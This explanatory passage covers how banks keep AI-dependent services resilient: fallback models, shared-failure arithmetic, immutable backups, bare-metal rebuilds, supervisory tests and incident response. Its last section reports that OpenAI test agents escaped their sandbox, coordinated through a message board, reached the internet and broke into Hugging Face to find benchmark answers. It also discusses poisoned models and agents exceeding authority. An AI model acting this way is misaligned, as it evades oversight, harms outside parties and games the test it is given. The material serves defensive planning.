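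Spare capacity at the second provider is the weak point of that plan. When a large AI provider fails, its other customers look for a replacement at the same time, so a bank without reserved capacity may have to wait, even if the two providers use different clouds.

### Why a replacement model needs its own tests

Two fraud models can be equally accurate and still give different scores to the same payment. If the bank stops payments that score above 0.9 on the main model, and the fallback model generally gives higher scores, the same limit might stop ten times as many payments. The bank has to choose a separate limit for each fallback model in advance, by running the model on past payments whose outcomes it knows. It has to repeat this regularly, because an old model misses new kinds of fraud.

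Language models differ less predictably. A second model may follow an instruction such as "never promise a refund" more loosely, refuse harmless questions about debt, or return an account number in a format that the bank's software cannot read. Average scores on a public test don't show these differences, so the bank needs its own test conversations. It can learn more by sending perhaps 2% of ordinary chats to the fallback every day, which also confirms that the keys, contracts and network connections still work.

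Switching to a fallback for credit decisions may be unfair, since two applicants with the same finances may get different answers before and after the switch. CPMI-IOSCO suggest that firms log the model version, input, output, confidence score and any human override for AI systems. Staff can use this log to find every loan application refused during the outage and reconsider it once the main model returns.

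### What happens when two sites share a cause of failure

A second site helps only if it keeps running when the first one stops. Suppose each of two sites has a 0.1% chance of being down at any given moment, or nearly nine hours a year. If the failures were independent, the chance of both being down at once would be 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million.

Now suppose that 5% of failures hit both sites. Writing p for the chance that one site is down and β for the shared portion, the chance that both are down is approximately

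P = β × p + [(1 − β) × p]²

The first term is 0.05 × 0.001, or one in 20,000. The second is less than one in a million, so it adds little to the total. The small shared portion makes a double failure about fifty times as likely as it would be if nothing were shared.

| Failures that hit both sites | Chance that both are down | Average time per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 | 32 seconds |
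| 1% | About 1 in 91,000 | 6 minutes |
| 5% | About 1 in 20,000 | 27 minutes |
| 20% | About 1 in 5,000 | 1 hour 45 minutes |

A third similar site would leave the figure at about one in 20,000 if the shared cause reached all three, so the money is better spent on reducing β. An average of 27 minutes a year could still mean one 22-hour outage every 50 years, which is far beyond the tolerance for card payments.

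War raises β because one enemy can strike several sites, as in the Gulf. A shared control plane also raises it, since one stolen account or faulty command can reach both sites. Running the same software at both sites raises it however far apart they are. In *Operational resilience in a macroprudential framework*, a Bank of England staff paper, Adeney, Hitchins and colleagues cite the worldwide outage of July 2024, which began with a flawed update from CrowdStrike. The bank's machines in two clouds on different continents would all have failed if they had installed that update.

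Attackers also look for whatever the sites share. Suppose 90% of failures are accidents, 2% of which hit both sites, and the other 10% are attacks, 50% of which hit both. The overall β is then 6.8%, and attacks account for nearly three-quarters of the double failures. A bank that estimates β only from its record of accidents will underestimate it.

### Whether a second cloud is worth the complexity

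A bank can reduce β by putting the second site on another company's cloud, with different software. CPMI-IOSCO describe such a "non-similar facility", which reproduces a firm's core functions with different technology. They recommend that the two sites also use different domain name services, so that the failure of one service does not cut customers off from both sites.

The objection is that the extra complexity causes its own failures. Engineers have to maintain two sets of settings, test every change twice and keep the data synchronised. CPMI-IOSCO warn that this may undermine the resilience the design is meant to provide. DBS's experience in Singapore in 2023 supports this warning, because a network misconfiguration delayed the recovery even though the backup site was available.

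The arithmetic also supports the objection. If a second cloud cuts β from 5% to 1%, the average time with both sites down falls from 27 minutes a year to 6. If the added complexity causes more than 21 minutes of outages a year, customers would be worse off on average.

But an average gives every minute equal weight. Configuration errors usually cause short outages, which may stay within the tolerance, while the loss of a cloud company's entire service could last weeks. The bank can also limit the complexity by duplicating very little. For card payments, the second cloud needs the ledger, the payment application and the fixed rules, but not the language model or the marketing tools. This smaller design seems worthwhile for payments at a large bank. A second cloud is hard to justify for chat, which has a three-day tolerance.

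### Backups that an attacker cannot alter

A second site usually copies changes from the first within seconds, including an attacker's changes. If an intruder deletes the card histories or encrypts them for ransom, both sites lose them at almost the same time. A backup therefore has to keep an earlier version of the data that nobody can change.

Write-once storage prevents anyone from overwriting or deleting a record for a fixed period. The storage system itself enforces the period, so an attacker who steals an administrator's account cannot shorten it. The period has to be longer than an attack might go unnoticed. For example, 30 days would be too short for tampering that takes six weeks to discover.

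Write-once storage also preserves corrupted data, so after an attack staff have to find the last state of the data from before the intruder arrived, which CPMI-IOSCO call the "golden point". They can compare the bank's records with those of other banks and payment systems to see where the records begin to differ. They should do this on machines cut off from the internet and the bank's normal network (an isolated recovery environment), so that malicious software in a backup cannot spread.

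Staff can then restore everything to the golden point and replay the genuine payments made since, or correct the damaged records while the service keeps running. The second method is quicker but suits only limited damage. In either case, the backup has to include the network settings and the staff login system, as well as the data, models and software.

### The fire at South Korea's government data centre

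On 26 September 2025, a fire at the National Information Resources Service in Daejeon stopped government websites and local offices' systems across South Korea. Workers moving backup batteries had switched off only one of eight circuit breakers and had not properly insulated the cables they disconnected, Kim reports from the state auditors' findings in *차단 없이 작업·매뉴얼은 PC 속에…국정자원 화재 '총체적 부실'*. The contractor had passed the job through another company to two unlicensed firms, according to The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026).

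The NIRS centre in Daejeon ran 709 systems, but only 54 had a disaster-recovery system, and staff used seven of these in the recovery. Of 690 backup facilities, 237 were in the same server room as the originals, and for some systems the fire destroyed both the original and the backup. None of the 96 systems in the room that burned had a standby server elsewhere, according to Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* (2025).

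The worst loss was G-Drive, where civil servants kept their working documents. It held 858 terabytes and had no backup because the ministry classed it as high-capacity, low-performance storage, according to Asia Business Daily's *"We Will Accelerate Recovery"... 858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost*. One ministry had reportedly kept all its work there. Officials believed final reports survived in another system, but the drafts and notes behind them were gone. The backup decision was based on the type of storage rather than the consequences of losing the contents. A bank makes the same mistake if it backs up its ledger but leaves its fraud model's training data without a backup because the data sits on cheap disks.

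A week after the fire, staff had restored 17% of the affected systems, and full recovery took 95 days. Of the 58 highest-priority systems, 12 took at least three weeks to restore, so a priority list is of little use without somewhere to restore the systems. The auditors estimated the damage, including costs to society, at 351.1 billion won (about $260 million), nearly six times the centre's own estimate. They also found that the centre had drawn up instructions for a battery fire a year earlier but left them on one official's computer. Banks should keep their recovery plans on paper and on devices that work without the bank's network.

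### Keeping a copy abroad

A copy in another building would have saved G-Drive, but the permanent data losses in the UAE showed that a bank needs a much more distant copy to protect its data in a regional war. Over thousands of kilometres, waiting for the remote copy to confirm every payment would slow payments down, so a bank normally lets that copy lag by seconds or minutes. For the fraud model, the lag has to stay below the one-minute recovery point.

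Data-location rules may forbid a copy abroad, and the UAE relaxed its rules only after the strikes. As a compromise, a bank can propose to its supervisor that it keep the encrypted data abroad and the keys at home, so that the foreign operator cannot read the data. The bank would then need to keep copies of the keys in several places at home, because the foreign copy would be useless if a strike destroyed them all. If the supervisor refuses, the bank may still be allowed to use the foreign site to store its software, rules and a model trained without identifiable records. It could restart fraud screening with these, although the scores would be less accurate without the card histories.

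### Rebuilding from bare metal

A thorough enough attack could leave a bank with intact backups but no trustworthy machine to restore them to. In August 2026, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, wrote to the G20 countries, stressing the importance of being able to restore critical systems and data from "bare metal", according to The Record's *Cyber risk from frontier AI most immediate concern to global finance*. In October, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, called for bare-metal recovery options for core services across the financial system, Cyprus Mail reported. The two appeals have a common origin, since the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, also chairs the board and signed its letter.

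Bare-metal recovery here means rebuilding essential functions from bare metal, which MITRE (2023), a US research organisation, calls "clean-slate" recovery. MITRE explicitly excludes switching to a system that is already running. The Reuters story in Cyprus Mail uses the term differently, for an independent system that can take over if the main one is compromised. The difference matters for the impact tolerance, because a standby might take over in minutes while a rebuild takes days or weeks.

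For the example bank, it might go as follows:

1. Staff take clean machines from storage or a separate supplier, and check the management controllers as well as the disks.
2. They build a new login system with new passwords and keys, because the attacker may hold the old ones.
3. They recreate the network and servers from a protected file of instructions, which is faster and less error-prone than setting each one up by hand.
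4. They restore the ledger to the golden point and reconcile it with other banks' records.
5. They start the payment application with fixed rules, and add the fraud model once it has passed its tests.
6. They show payment systems and other banks that the new machines are clean, and reconnect.

Restoring only the essentials saves a lot of time. At 10 gigabits a second, copying 20 terabytes of core data takes about four and a half hours, while 500 terabytes takes more than four and a half days. Investigation and checking usually cause most of the delay. Nevada needed 28 days to restore its networks after a cyberattack in August 2025, and a state official credited discipline and practice for finishing in that time, according to KTNV's *State cyberattack leads to changes in Nevada IT policies*. Britain's National Risk Register includes a worst case in which an attacker overwrites financial firms'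 data and restoration takes years.

A rebuild will therefore not meet a 30-minute tolerance. A bank that wants card payments to survive this kind of attack also needs a small standby system that shares no accounts, software updates or open connections with the main systems. The bank still needs the rebuild so that it can recover if the standby fails too, and so that it has systems to return to.

Independent recovery systems are expensive to build and maintain, according to Khaleej Times, whose sources gave no figure. UK authorities plan to work with the industry rather than impose new requirements. The European Central Bank has gone further, giving the banks it supervises until the end of October 2026 to produce plans against AI-enabled attacks, including better backup and recovery.

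### Judging what the protection is worth

*The Value of Resilience*, a UK Treasury report from July 2026, contains figures a bank could start with. The consultancy KPMG modelled how much ransomware might cost financial firms of different sizes in a year.

| Firm's annual revenue | Average loss | Median loss | Loss exceeded in 1 year in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under £1 billion | £1.5 million | £0 | £35 million |
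| £1 billion to £10 billion | £9.8 million | £0 | £232 million |
| £10 billion to £100 billion | £22.3 million | £0 | £466 million |

Over ten years, a firm has a nearly 10% chance of at least one loss larger than the figure in the last column. A board can easily see recovery systems as waste, though, because the firm loses nothing in at least half of the modelled years.

Suppose a mid-sized bank could have a bare-metal system and standby for £8 million a year, and that they would cut its ransomware losses by a quarter. The bank would just break even, counting both its average loss and the cost of holding enough capital to survive the severe loss. The average loss is £9.8 million a year. The severe loss is £222 million higher, and if keeping that much capital in reserve costs 10% a year, the bank pays £22 million for it. The risk therefore costs about £32 million a year, a quarter of which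 is £8 million. If the bank counted only the average loss, it would save about £2.5 million a year, too little to justify the spending.

The case for spending the money then depends on whether a reduction of a quarter is realistic, and there is little evidence for any such figure. The UK government report includes a graph of how stronger resilience would reduce losses, but the reductions come from expert judgement. KPMG and Accenture, which supplied much of the analysis, also sell advice on the subject. If the true reduction were 10%, the bank would pay £8 million for a benefit of £3.2 million.

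The benefit may be larger than the model estimates. The model draws on incidents from 2008 to 2025, before AI agents could break into a hardened network alone, and it covers ransomware but not a state's attempt to destroy data. It also counts only the firm's own losses, whereas much of the harm from a long payments outage falls on customers, shops and other banks. A bank that weighs only its own costs will spend less than the public would want, which is the best argument for supervisors to set a minimum if collaboration produces too little. Until better data exists, a bank can start with write-once backups and fixed rules for payments, which are relatively cheap, and calculate how much each more expensive layer would have to reduce losses to pay for itself.

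## Testing the plan and having it judged by supervisors

The recovery and switching times in a bank's plan are estimates until staff have measured them. While the European Central Bank (ECB) was testing euro area banks in 2024, KPMG (2024) saw signs that some could not recover as fast as their plans required. KPMG sells help with this problem and so has a commercial interest in reporting it, but DBS's slow recovery in Singapore in 2023 also suggests that the problem is real.

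### What each kind of test can reveal

| Test | What people do | What it can reveal | What it usually misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion exercise | Managers talk through an invented incident | Unclear authority, plans that contradict each other | Whether the technology works |
| Live switch-over | Staff move real customers to the fallback and back | Expired keys, too little capacity, hidden links to the main system | Damage by an attacker, because the main system is still healthy |
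| Full restoration | Staff rebuild a service from backup on clean machines | The true recovery time, missing settings, unreadable backups | Whether anyone would notice an attack in time |
| Attack by hired testers | Specialists try to break into live systems | Weak passwords, poor monitoring, slow response | Recovery, because the testers stop before doing damage |
| Sector-wide simulation | Many firms and authorities face the same event at once | Fallbacks that all rely on one supplier | Technical faults inside each firm |

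A discussion exercise costs little, but it needs the people who would make the decisions. Firms in the Financial Conduct Authority's Cyber Coordination Group, which has up to 140 members, reported a material benefit when senior managers actively took part, according to Regulation Tomorrow.

One successful switch-over is weak evidence that a fallback is reliable. A fallback that works only 80% of the time has a 41% chance of passing four tests in a row. After n successes and no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 53% after four tests, 22% after twelve and 3% after a hundred. Twelve quarterly tests take three years, and the bank will have changed the system many times by then. The few ordinary chats that the bank sends to its fallback every day provide a longer record, but they never test the full load.

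Reading back one file shows only that a backup exists. In a full restoration, staff rebuild everything the service needs, then run the fixed test cases on the restored fraud model to check whether the backup was poisoned too.

Many countries have official schemes for tests by hired attackers. The UK uses CBEST, and the EU uses TIBER-EU, which the ECB and national central banks published in 2018. DORA requires firms selected by authorities to undergo such a test at least every three years. Threat-intelligence specialists first study who might attack the bank and how. Testers then imitate those attackers for at least twelve weeks. Only a few people at the bank know about the test, so the security team reacts as it would to a real intruder.

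Between these tests, a bank can use AI to look for flaws. UK regulators warn that advanced models may give different results when they assess the same system twice, according to Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (2026). If one run has a 60% chance of finding a given flaw, three independent runs have a 94% chance. Runs of the same model are not fully independent, so the real gain is smaller. Staff also still have to check each finding.

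According to Altiorem's *Cyber risk stress testing for banks*, a sector-wide test can show how trouble spreads only if it includes payment systems and outside technology suppliers as well as banks. The Bank of England is considering AI scenarios for CBEST and for STAR-FS, a similar scheme for a wider range of firms. UK Finance, a trade body, reports that these scenarios would emphasise several firms losing service at once and having less time to respond.

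### The ECB's test of 109 banks

In January 2024, the ECB gave 109 of the banks it supervises the same hypothetical scenario, in which every preventive measure had failed and an attack had severely damaged the databases of their core systems. The banks had to show that they could work out which services would fail, notify customers, suppliers and police, and keep operating through workarounds. They also had to show that they could restore backed-up data and get the affected systems running again (ECB, 2024).

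All 109 banks answered a questionnaire and supplied documents. KPMG counted 395 questions, and a typical bank spent hundreds of hours on them. Only 28 banks also carried out an actual recovery, gave the ECB proof that it had worked, and received a visit from supervisors. The ECB judged the other 81, about three-quarters of the total, on their answers and documents alone.

The ECB concluded that banks had response and recovery frameworks but needed to improve them. It told banks to work on continuity after an attack, backups and oversight of outside suppliers, according to The Star's *ECB's cyber security test shows 'room for improvement' for banks* (2024). Claims Journal's *Banks Need to Prioritize Spending on Cyber Defenses, ECB Says* (2024) repeats an earlier Bloomberg report of material weaknesses at several lenders.

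The ECB's announcement names no bank and gives no pass rate, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the 28 recoveries met the banks' own time limits. This secrecy has a purpose, since attackers could use the details. But the results did not affect banks' capital requirements either, so the main pressure to fix the faults came from supervisors' follow-up. Two years later, the ECB was still urging banks to address open findings, including those from this test.

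### What hired attackers found in Britain

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic* (2025) covers 13 tests at banks, insurers, asset managers and market infrastructures. The testers' methods succeeded 469 times, about 36 times per test. This figure counts each successful step of an attack, such as obtaining a password or moving to another machine.

Most of the weaknesses were basic. Some firms had left systems unpatched or badly configured. Staff kept passwords in spreadsheets and open shared folders, and some helpdesks barely checked callers' identities. Accounts had more permissions than they needed. Some firms had not separated their test systems from those that serve customers, and poorly adjusted monitoring missed intruders in the early stages of an attack.

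The review does not say how many firms had each weakness, and its 13 important firms are not a representative sample of the industry. The findings still matter for AI services, because an intruder who finds the password to a fraud model's data store in a shared folder can poison the data without any new technique.

The same firms also graded their own threat intelligence, the work of learning who might attack and how. On average, they scored above their targets in every area. Threat intelligence is only one part of defence, so these scores don't contradict the testers' success. However, a board should not accept a self-assessment in place of a test.

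After a test, the regulators want firms to check that each repair has been made, works, and reduces the risk. They also encourage firms to hire a different testing company next time, because a new team may try something the last one did not.

### An exercise: the AI provider withdraws its model

Few firms have practised responding to the loss of an AI supplier that may also be passing an attack on to them. A&O Shearman's *Proposed Financial Services Cyber And AI Guidance* (2026) describes what a bank has to do when a supplier is breached. The bank has to decide whether to cut the connection before the attacker can use it, often when its only information is a standard statement sent to every customer. It also has to know how long its own services can run without the supplier.

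The exercise below is for a bank that uses a provider's language model to answer customers in chat. An AI agent based on the same model can block and unblock cards. Five other banks use the model, and all six have chosen the same fallback provider. The organisers hold the exercise on a real Friday evening because they also want to test weekend staffing.

| Time | Event the organisers announce | Decision demanded | Sign of failure |
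|---|---|---|---|
| Friday 18:10 | The provider emails that an intruder may have reached the servers running the model | Who takes charge? | The email goes to a buyer who has left for the weekend |
| 18:30 | Logs show that the agent has unblocked 14 cards since 15:00, compared with two on a normal day | Stop the agent, or cut the whole connection? | Nobody on duty knows how to stop it |
| 19:00 | The provider repeats its first statement and promises news at 21:00 | Act on incomplete information, or wait? | The meeting breaks up until 21:00 |
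| 19:30 | The provider withdraws the model from all customers | Start the fallback? | The fallback cannot log in |
| 20:15 | The second provider, flooded with requests, limits customers without reserved capacity | Which customers come first? | The bank's contract reserves nothing |
| 21:00 | 390 people are waiting on the phone | Call in staff? Answer lost-card calls first? | Callers with stolen cards wait behind everyone else |
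| Saturday 10:00 | The provider reports that altered weights may have been in use since 18:00 on Wednesday | Which answers and card changes need review? | The bank's logs do not show which model version answered |
| 16:00 | The provider offers an older version of the model | What evidence is enough to reconnect? | Staff rely on the provider's assurance |

The organisers leave the providers and customers out of the live part. They use a test copy of the chat service, but its login account is real, and they cancel it when the players decide to. In a discussion alone, a manager could say "we switch to the second provider" and nobody would test whether the switch worked.

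The bank's software reaches both providers through one gateway, using one account. Security staff sensibly cancel that account because the intruder may have copied its key, but this also locks the bank out of its fallback and causes the login failure at 19:30. The only person who can approve a new account is away until Saturday. The remedy is a separate account for the fallback, with its own key and a weekend approver, followed by another test with the first account disabled.

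If 900 people an hour use chat on a Friday evening and a third of them phone when it fails, calls rise from the usual 200 an hour to 500. Forty staff who each take six calls an hour can answer 240, so the phone queue grows by 260 an hour and reaches 390 after an hour and a half. The last person in it will wait more than 90 minutes.

After Saturday's news, the players also have to review what the altered model may have done. At 20,000 conversations a day, it could have handled about 41,000 since Wednesday evening. Reading them at 30 an hour would take nearly 1,400 hours. The agent's card changes are fewer and more dangerous, so the players should start with those.

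Observers record the times, which might look like this:

| Measurement | Limit | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| From the warning until someone with authority reads it | 2 hours | 55 minutes |
| From then until the decision to cut the connection | 4 hours | 40 minutes |
| From the order to switch until the fallback answers test questions | 60 hours | 17 hours |
| Checking the fallback's answers | 6 hours | 3 hours |
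| From the warning until the agent stops | 15 minutes | 80 minutes |
| Longest wait for a caller with a lost card | 10 minutes | Over 90 minutes |

The bank easily meets its three-day tolerance for chat, so it would pass if the report covered only chat. But the managers decided to cut the connection only at 19:45, 15 minutes after the provider had withdrawn the model. Until the provider did so, an agent that an intruder might be controlling could still unblock stolen cards. The bank's time limits for noticing a problem and deciding what to do suit an outage, when waiting only prolongs the disruption, but it needs much shorter limits for a suspected compromise.

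### The ECB's letter of July 2026

In a letter dated 7 July 2026, Claudia Buch, who chairs the ECB's Supervisory Board, asked the chief executives of the banks that the ECB supervises directly for an action plan by 31 October (Buch, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, 2026). The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole, published a warning the same day. Its board had raised its rating of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June (ESRB, *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system*, 2026).

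The right-hand column applies Buch's general requests to card-fraud screening.

| When | What the ECB wants | What it might mean for the fraud service |
|---|---|---|
| Short term | Protection first for systems exposed to the internet | Remove any public route to the inference server |
| Short term | Faster repair of software flaws | Agree with the vendor how soon it must install urgent fixes |
| Short term | Better monitoring, with AI where useful | Raise an alarm when anyone changes the model or its blocking limit |
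| Short term | Checks on suppliers' readiness | Ask the vendor and the cloud company for evidence |
| Structural | Several layers of defence, and replacement of outdated technology | Separate the card histories from the office network |
| Structural | Better crisis management, recovery and sharing of information | Practise losing the model and its cloud region together |

Buch wants banks to assume that intruders will get past their outer defences. She suggests exercises on very fast attacks, previously unknown flaws, ransomware or destruction, and the loss of a supplier or cloud service. She also expects managers to check whether they have enough money and staff for the work. To free some of those staff, the ECB postponed its annual IT risk questionnaire from September 2026 to February 2027 and said it would consider adjusting other inspections case by case.

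The deadline applied only to the plan, which had to set a timetable for carrying out each measure. Supervisors then discuss each plan with the bank and follow its progress. The ECB also promised to compare the plans and share its conclusions with the banks, but it did not promise to publish those conclusions. In October, an unnamed person told Reuters that euro area banks were having to map their use of AI and make sure they could switch systems off and restart them in a controlled way. That person saw significant gaps at some firms, according to Khaleej Times.

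### What other authorities want

| Authority | Form and date | Main requests | Binding date |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECB | Letter to chief executives, 7 July 2026 | An action plan with resources, people and timetables | 31 October for the plan |
| European Supervisory Authorities | Statement, 31 July 2026 | Prevention, detection and management of risk, in proportion to the firm | None |
| UK regulators | Draft guidance, 19 November 2026 | Evidence that controls and recovery work, with clear responsibility at the top | None; comments close on 26 February 2027 |
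| US agencies | Questions to banks, reported in October 2026 | Control over AI agents | None reported |

The European Supervisory Authorities' *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks from frontier AI* (2026) covers many more firms than the ECB's letter, including small ones. Its annex gives examples but adds no requirements. Two of the examples would improve many recovery plans. One is that firms should consider patching their disaster-recovery and backup systems as quickly as their main ones, and the other is that they should make sure backups do not face the same risks as the originals. The authorities also doubt that a yearly penetration test is enough against attackers who can learn from each failed attempt and try again at once.

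The UK draft comes from the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority. It creates no new rules, but the regulators would use it to judge whether firms comply with existing ones. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *UK Regulators Sharpen Expectations For Firms On Cyber Risk And Resilience* (2026) notes that the regulators expect some firms to find gaps that they will have to close. Firms would measure themselves against the National Cyber Security Centre's Cyber Assessment Framework, an existing set of security outcomes.

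Several of the draft's expectations fit the Friday exercise. A&O Shearman reports that firms would need clear authority to decide with incomplete information, and a record of the risks of taking core systems offline. They would also have to test whether recovery still works when something it depends on is compromised or missing. The Paypers reports that firms should be able to rebuild critical systems from scratch without relying on backups the attacker may have reached.

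Supervisors can hold senior managers personally responsible. In an earlier case, the Prudential Regulation Authority found that a senior manager had not taken reasonable steps, because the supplier confirmations the manager relied on were partly statements of intent.

US regulators have asked narrower questions. According to unnamed sources, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation have asked banks what limits they set on AI agents, who approves and monitors the agents' actions, and whether the bank can trace each decision afterwards. They have also asked what stops an agent from exceeding its authority and how staff can shut it down. The sources said the regulators were still gathering information and not yet telling banks what to do. The agencies declined to comment.

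### A fixed date or room for judgement

A deadline makes a board find money and people now. It also gives the ECB all its banks' plans at the same time, so the ECB can see which are unusually weak and which rely on the same supplier. The UK draft will not be final before spring 2027, so a bank there can wait several more months.

The drawback of setting a deadline for a plan is that banks can meet it by submitting a document, without showing that the plan works. In the 2024 stress test, most banks could describe how they would recover, but fewer had to demonstrate it. A plan can also become outdated quickly. Banks had to send theirs to the ECB a month before AISI published its Zero Energy results.

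Guidance without a deadline lets firms address their worst weaknesses first, and regulators can revise it as the technology changes. The UK regulators plan to update their separate advice on AI periodically. "Our response shouldn't always be more rules," said Nikhil Rathi, who heads the Financial Conduct Authority, according to ITPro's *Financial watchdogs urge banks to bolster cyber resilience*. Firms may also answer open questions, like those from the US agencies, more frankly than they would a demand for a finished plan. But a firm may not know how much is enough until a supervisor or an attacker finds that it did too little.

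The ECB and UK approaches are more alike in practice than they look. DORA already binds the banks the ECB supervises, while UK firms have binding rules on operational resilience and UK regulators can hold managers personally responsible. A deadline seems most useful when it applies to something an outsider can check. The ECB could have asked every bank to report the measured result of one full restoration by a set date, and let each bank choose its technology. Running this test would take longer than writing a plan, so banks with old systems would need a later deadline.

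### How far the documents cover attacks on AI

Most of this guidance is about attackers who use AI. In her letter, Buch covers cloud disruption and asks banks to consider the risk from their own use of advanced models, but she does not mention data poisoning, stolen weights or physical attacks on data centres. The European Supervisory Authorities say that firms should include AI components in their inventories, and point out that providers of the most powerful models have cybersecurity duties under the EU's AI Act. They do not explain how a bank would test whether someone had tampered with a model.

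The UK's non-binding advice on AI, which is separate from the draft guidance, deals mainly with faster attacks and patching, but it also calls for human oversight of AI that is "capable of changing outcomes". The draft guidance is neutral about technology, so it covers a poisoned model only by implication. The US questions come closest to treating AI as something that can go wrong inside the bank, though they concentrate on agents that exceed their authority. An earlier statement by the G7 Cyber Expert Group does list weaknesses in the design and data of AI systems among the risks.

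There is a case for this emphasis, because attacks made with AI are already frequent and the controls that stop them often stop attacks on AI systems too. Patching and strong passwords, for example, protect a fraud-detection model as well as a ledger. Rules about particular attacks on models might also be out of date within a year.

However, a bank could follow all this guidance and still never practise for the failures peculiar to AI. An availability test would not detect a poisoned fraud model, and an exercise in which the cloud returns after a day would not prepare a bank for a permanent loss like the one in Bahrain. A bank can add both cases to its own testing programme without waiting for a supervisor.

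### Telling a tested plan from a written one

A board member or supervisor can ask to see the following:

- a date and a measured time beside every recovery time in the plan, with the name of whoever took the measurement;
- a test in which staff disabled the main login system and the fallback still worked;
- at least one failure, its repair and a second test of the repair, since a record of nothing but successes suggests that the tests were too easy;
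- a model restored from backup on clean machines, with its score on the bank's fixed test cases;
- results of suppliers' own recovery tests, rather than letters saying that they intend to recover;
- the name of the person who can cut off an AI provider this Friday evening without asking anyone else;
- a last test more recent than the last major change of model, supplier or cloud region.

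## Responding to a security failure in an AI system

The person who can cut off an AI provider outside working hours also has to know what to do next. Security teams usually detect an intrusion, put someone in charge, contain the damage, preserve evidence, revoke credentials, rebuild, check the integrity of the rebuilt systems, and return to service, in that order. The steps overlap in practice, since a team may find another stolen key during the rebuild.

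The order also suits AI systems, but each step involves extra work. The intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented example, because both Hugging Face and the company whose agents attacked it have published detailed accounts.

### What each company knew

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws, and had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities. The agents left their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

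| Date in 2026 | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to agents probing the research network. They let the test continue. | |
| 5 July | After a server fails, an alert leads staff to find that agents had taken administrator control of it. They take it offline and start to replace it. | |
| 7 July | Cyber tests resume. | |
| 11–13 July | Does not know that its agents are attacking another company. | Agents compromise part of its production systems until its security team cuts them off. |
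| 16 July | | Discloses an intrusion by AI agents, without knowing whose model runs them. |
| 17 July | Asks, as a customer, whether its own data is affected. | |
| 19 July | An alert shows unusual activity by internal accounts. | |
| 20 July | Finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and makes contact. | Confirms that it has already replaced two of them. |
| 21 July | Publicly confirms that its models were involved. | |

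Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions that the agents took between 9 and 13 July, according to its summary in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seem to relate to ExploitGym and a similar test. About two-thirds of the actions took place on the Saturday and Sunday, based on the daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. All three of OpenAI's alerts also came at a weekend.

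Hugging Face knew what the attacker had done but not who was responsible. OpenAI knew by 5 July that its agents had taken over an internal server. In late May, one of its internal teams had seen agents leaving messages for one another on a message board and reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. The leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know about the message board or understand its significance, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

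OpenAI's decision to resume testing on 7 July probably mattered more than the alert of 27 June, which had given it an early chance to stop the test. By 7 July, staff had confirmed a serious compromise. They had fixed the flaws the agents used, but the models were unchanged, and some had been in training while agents could exchange messages and reach the internet. On 8 July, agents reached the internet again by another route. If OpenAI had kept the tests paused until it understood why the agents were cooperating, the intrusion three days later would probably not have happened.

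OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response. It also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate is hard to judge, because the company has since improved its monitoring using lessons from this incident.

### Detecting the failure and taking charge

Security teams can often detect an intruder by a login from an unusual place or a known piece of malicious software. An AI agent can be harder to detect because it already has a valid login, and its work may consist of thousands of short sessions that each look harmless. According to noze, several of Hugging Face's security tools produced alerts during the attack, but the company did not raise the alerts' severity or connect them soon enough.

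A bank can detect a security failure more easily if it collects all of an agent's sessions in one place and counts the agent's actions. Warning signs include a jump in card changes, repeated requests that the bank's systems refuse, and the first use of an unfamiliar tool. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* adds unusual use of computing power. According to SANS, a security training organisation, decoy accounts also work well because agents cannot easily tell them from real ones.

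The alert of 5 July began when a server failed because the agents had sent it too much traffic. Staff found the compromise while restoring the server. Operations teams normally restart an overloaded server as fast as they can, but if an AI agent uses it, they should first check what the agent was doing.

Odd behaviour by an AI agent may be a software fault, a flaw in the model or an attack, and a different team handles each, so deciding who is in charge is harder than usual. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, advises firms to settle ownership in advance among the security operations centre, the application team and the AI platform team. The *AI Incident Response Framework* (2026) from CoSAI, a coalition of technology companies, includes sample playbooks and a matrix of responsibilities that a bank could adapt.

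OpenAI has since adopted a rule that would also suit a bank. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company aims to send these alerts within 30 minutes of its monitors finding a problem, so a pause should come within about an hour of detection. Staff therefore need evidence to keep an agent running, instead of having to justify stopping it as they did on 27 June.

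### Stopping an agent without stopping the service

Staff can contain many ordinary intrusions by disconnecting a few machines, but an AI agent may run on hundreds of machines for a few minutes each, so disconnecting one does little to stop it. OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs on 19 July but took until 23 July to shut down all the work it knew of that used the same family of models. On 29 July it found another version still running. A bank therefore needs a list of every place where an agent runs, including test systems and vendors' products.

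The most dependable place to stop an agent is in the systems it acts on. The chat agent in the Friday exercise, for example, changes cards through the bank's card system. If staff remove its permission there, its requests fail, even if the agent keeps sending them or the AI provider can't be reached. The chat window can still show customers the opening hours and pass card requests to staff.

Removing the agent's permission works only if the agent has its own account. If it shares one with the rest of the chat software, removing the permission may break other functions. The card system also has to check the permission at every request, because an access token issued at 18:00 for one hour could otherwise work until 19:00. Staff also have to cancel any tasks the agent has already queued.

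Prompting the agent to stop is a weak control, because a model that an intruder has altered may not follow the instruction. Recorded Future similarly advises firms to treat prompts and refusals as one layer of protection and to ensure that network and credential limits still work without them.

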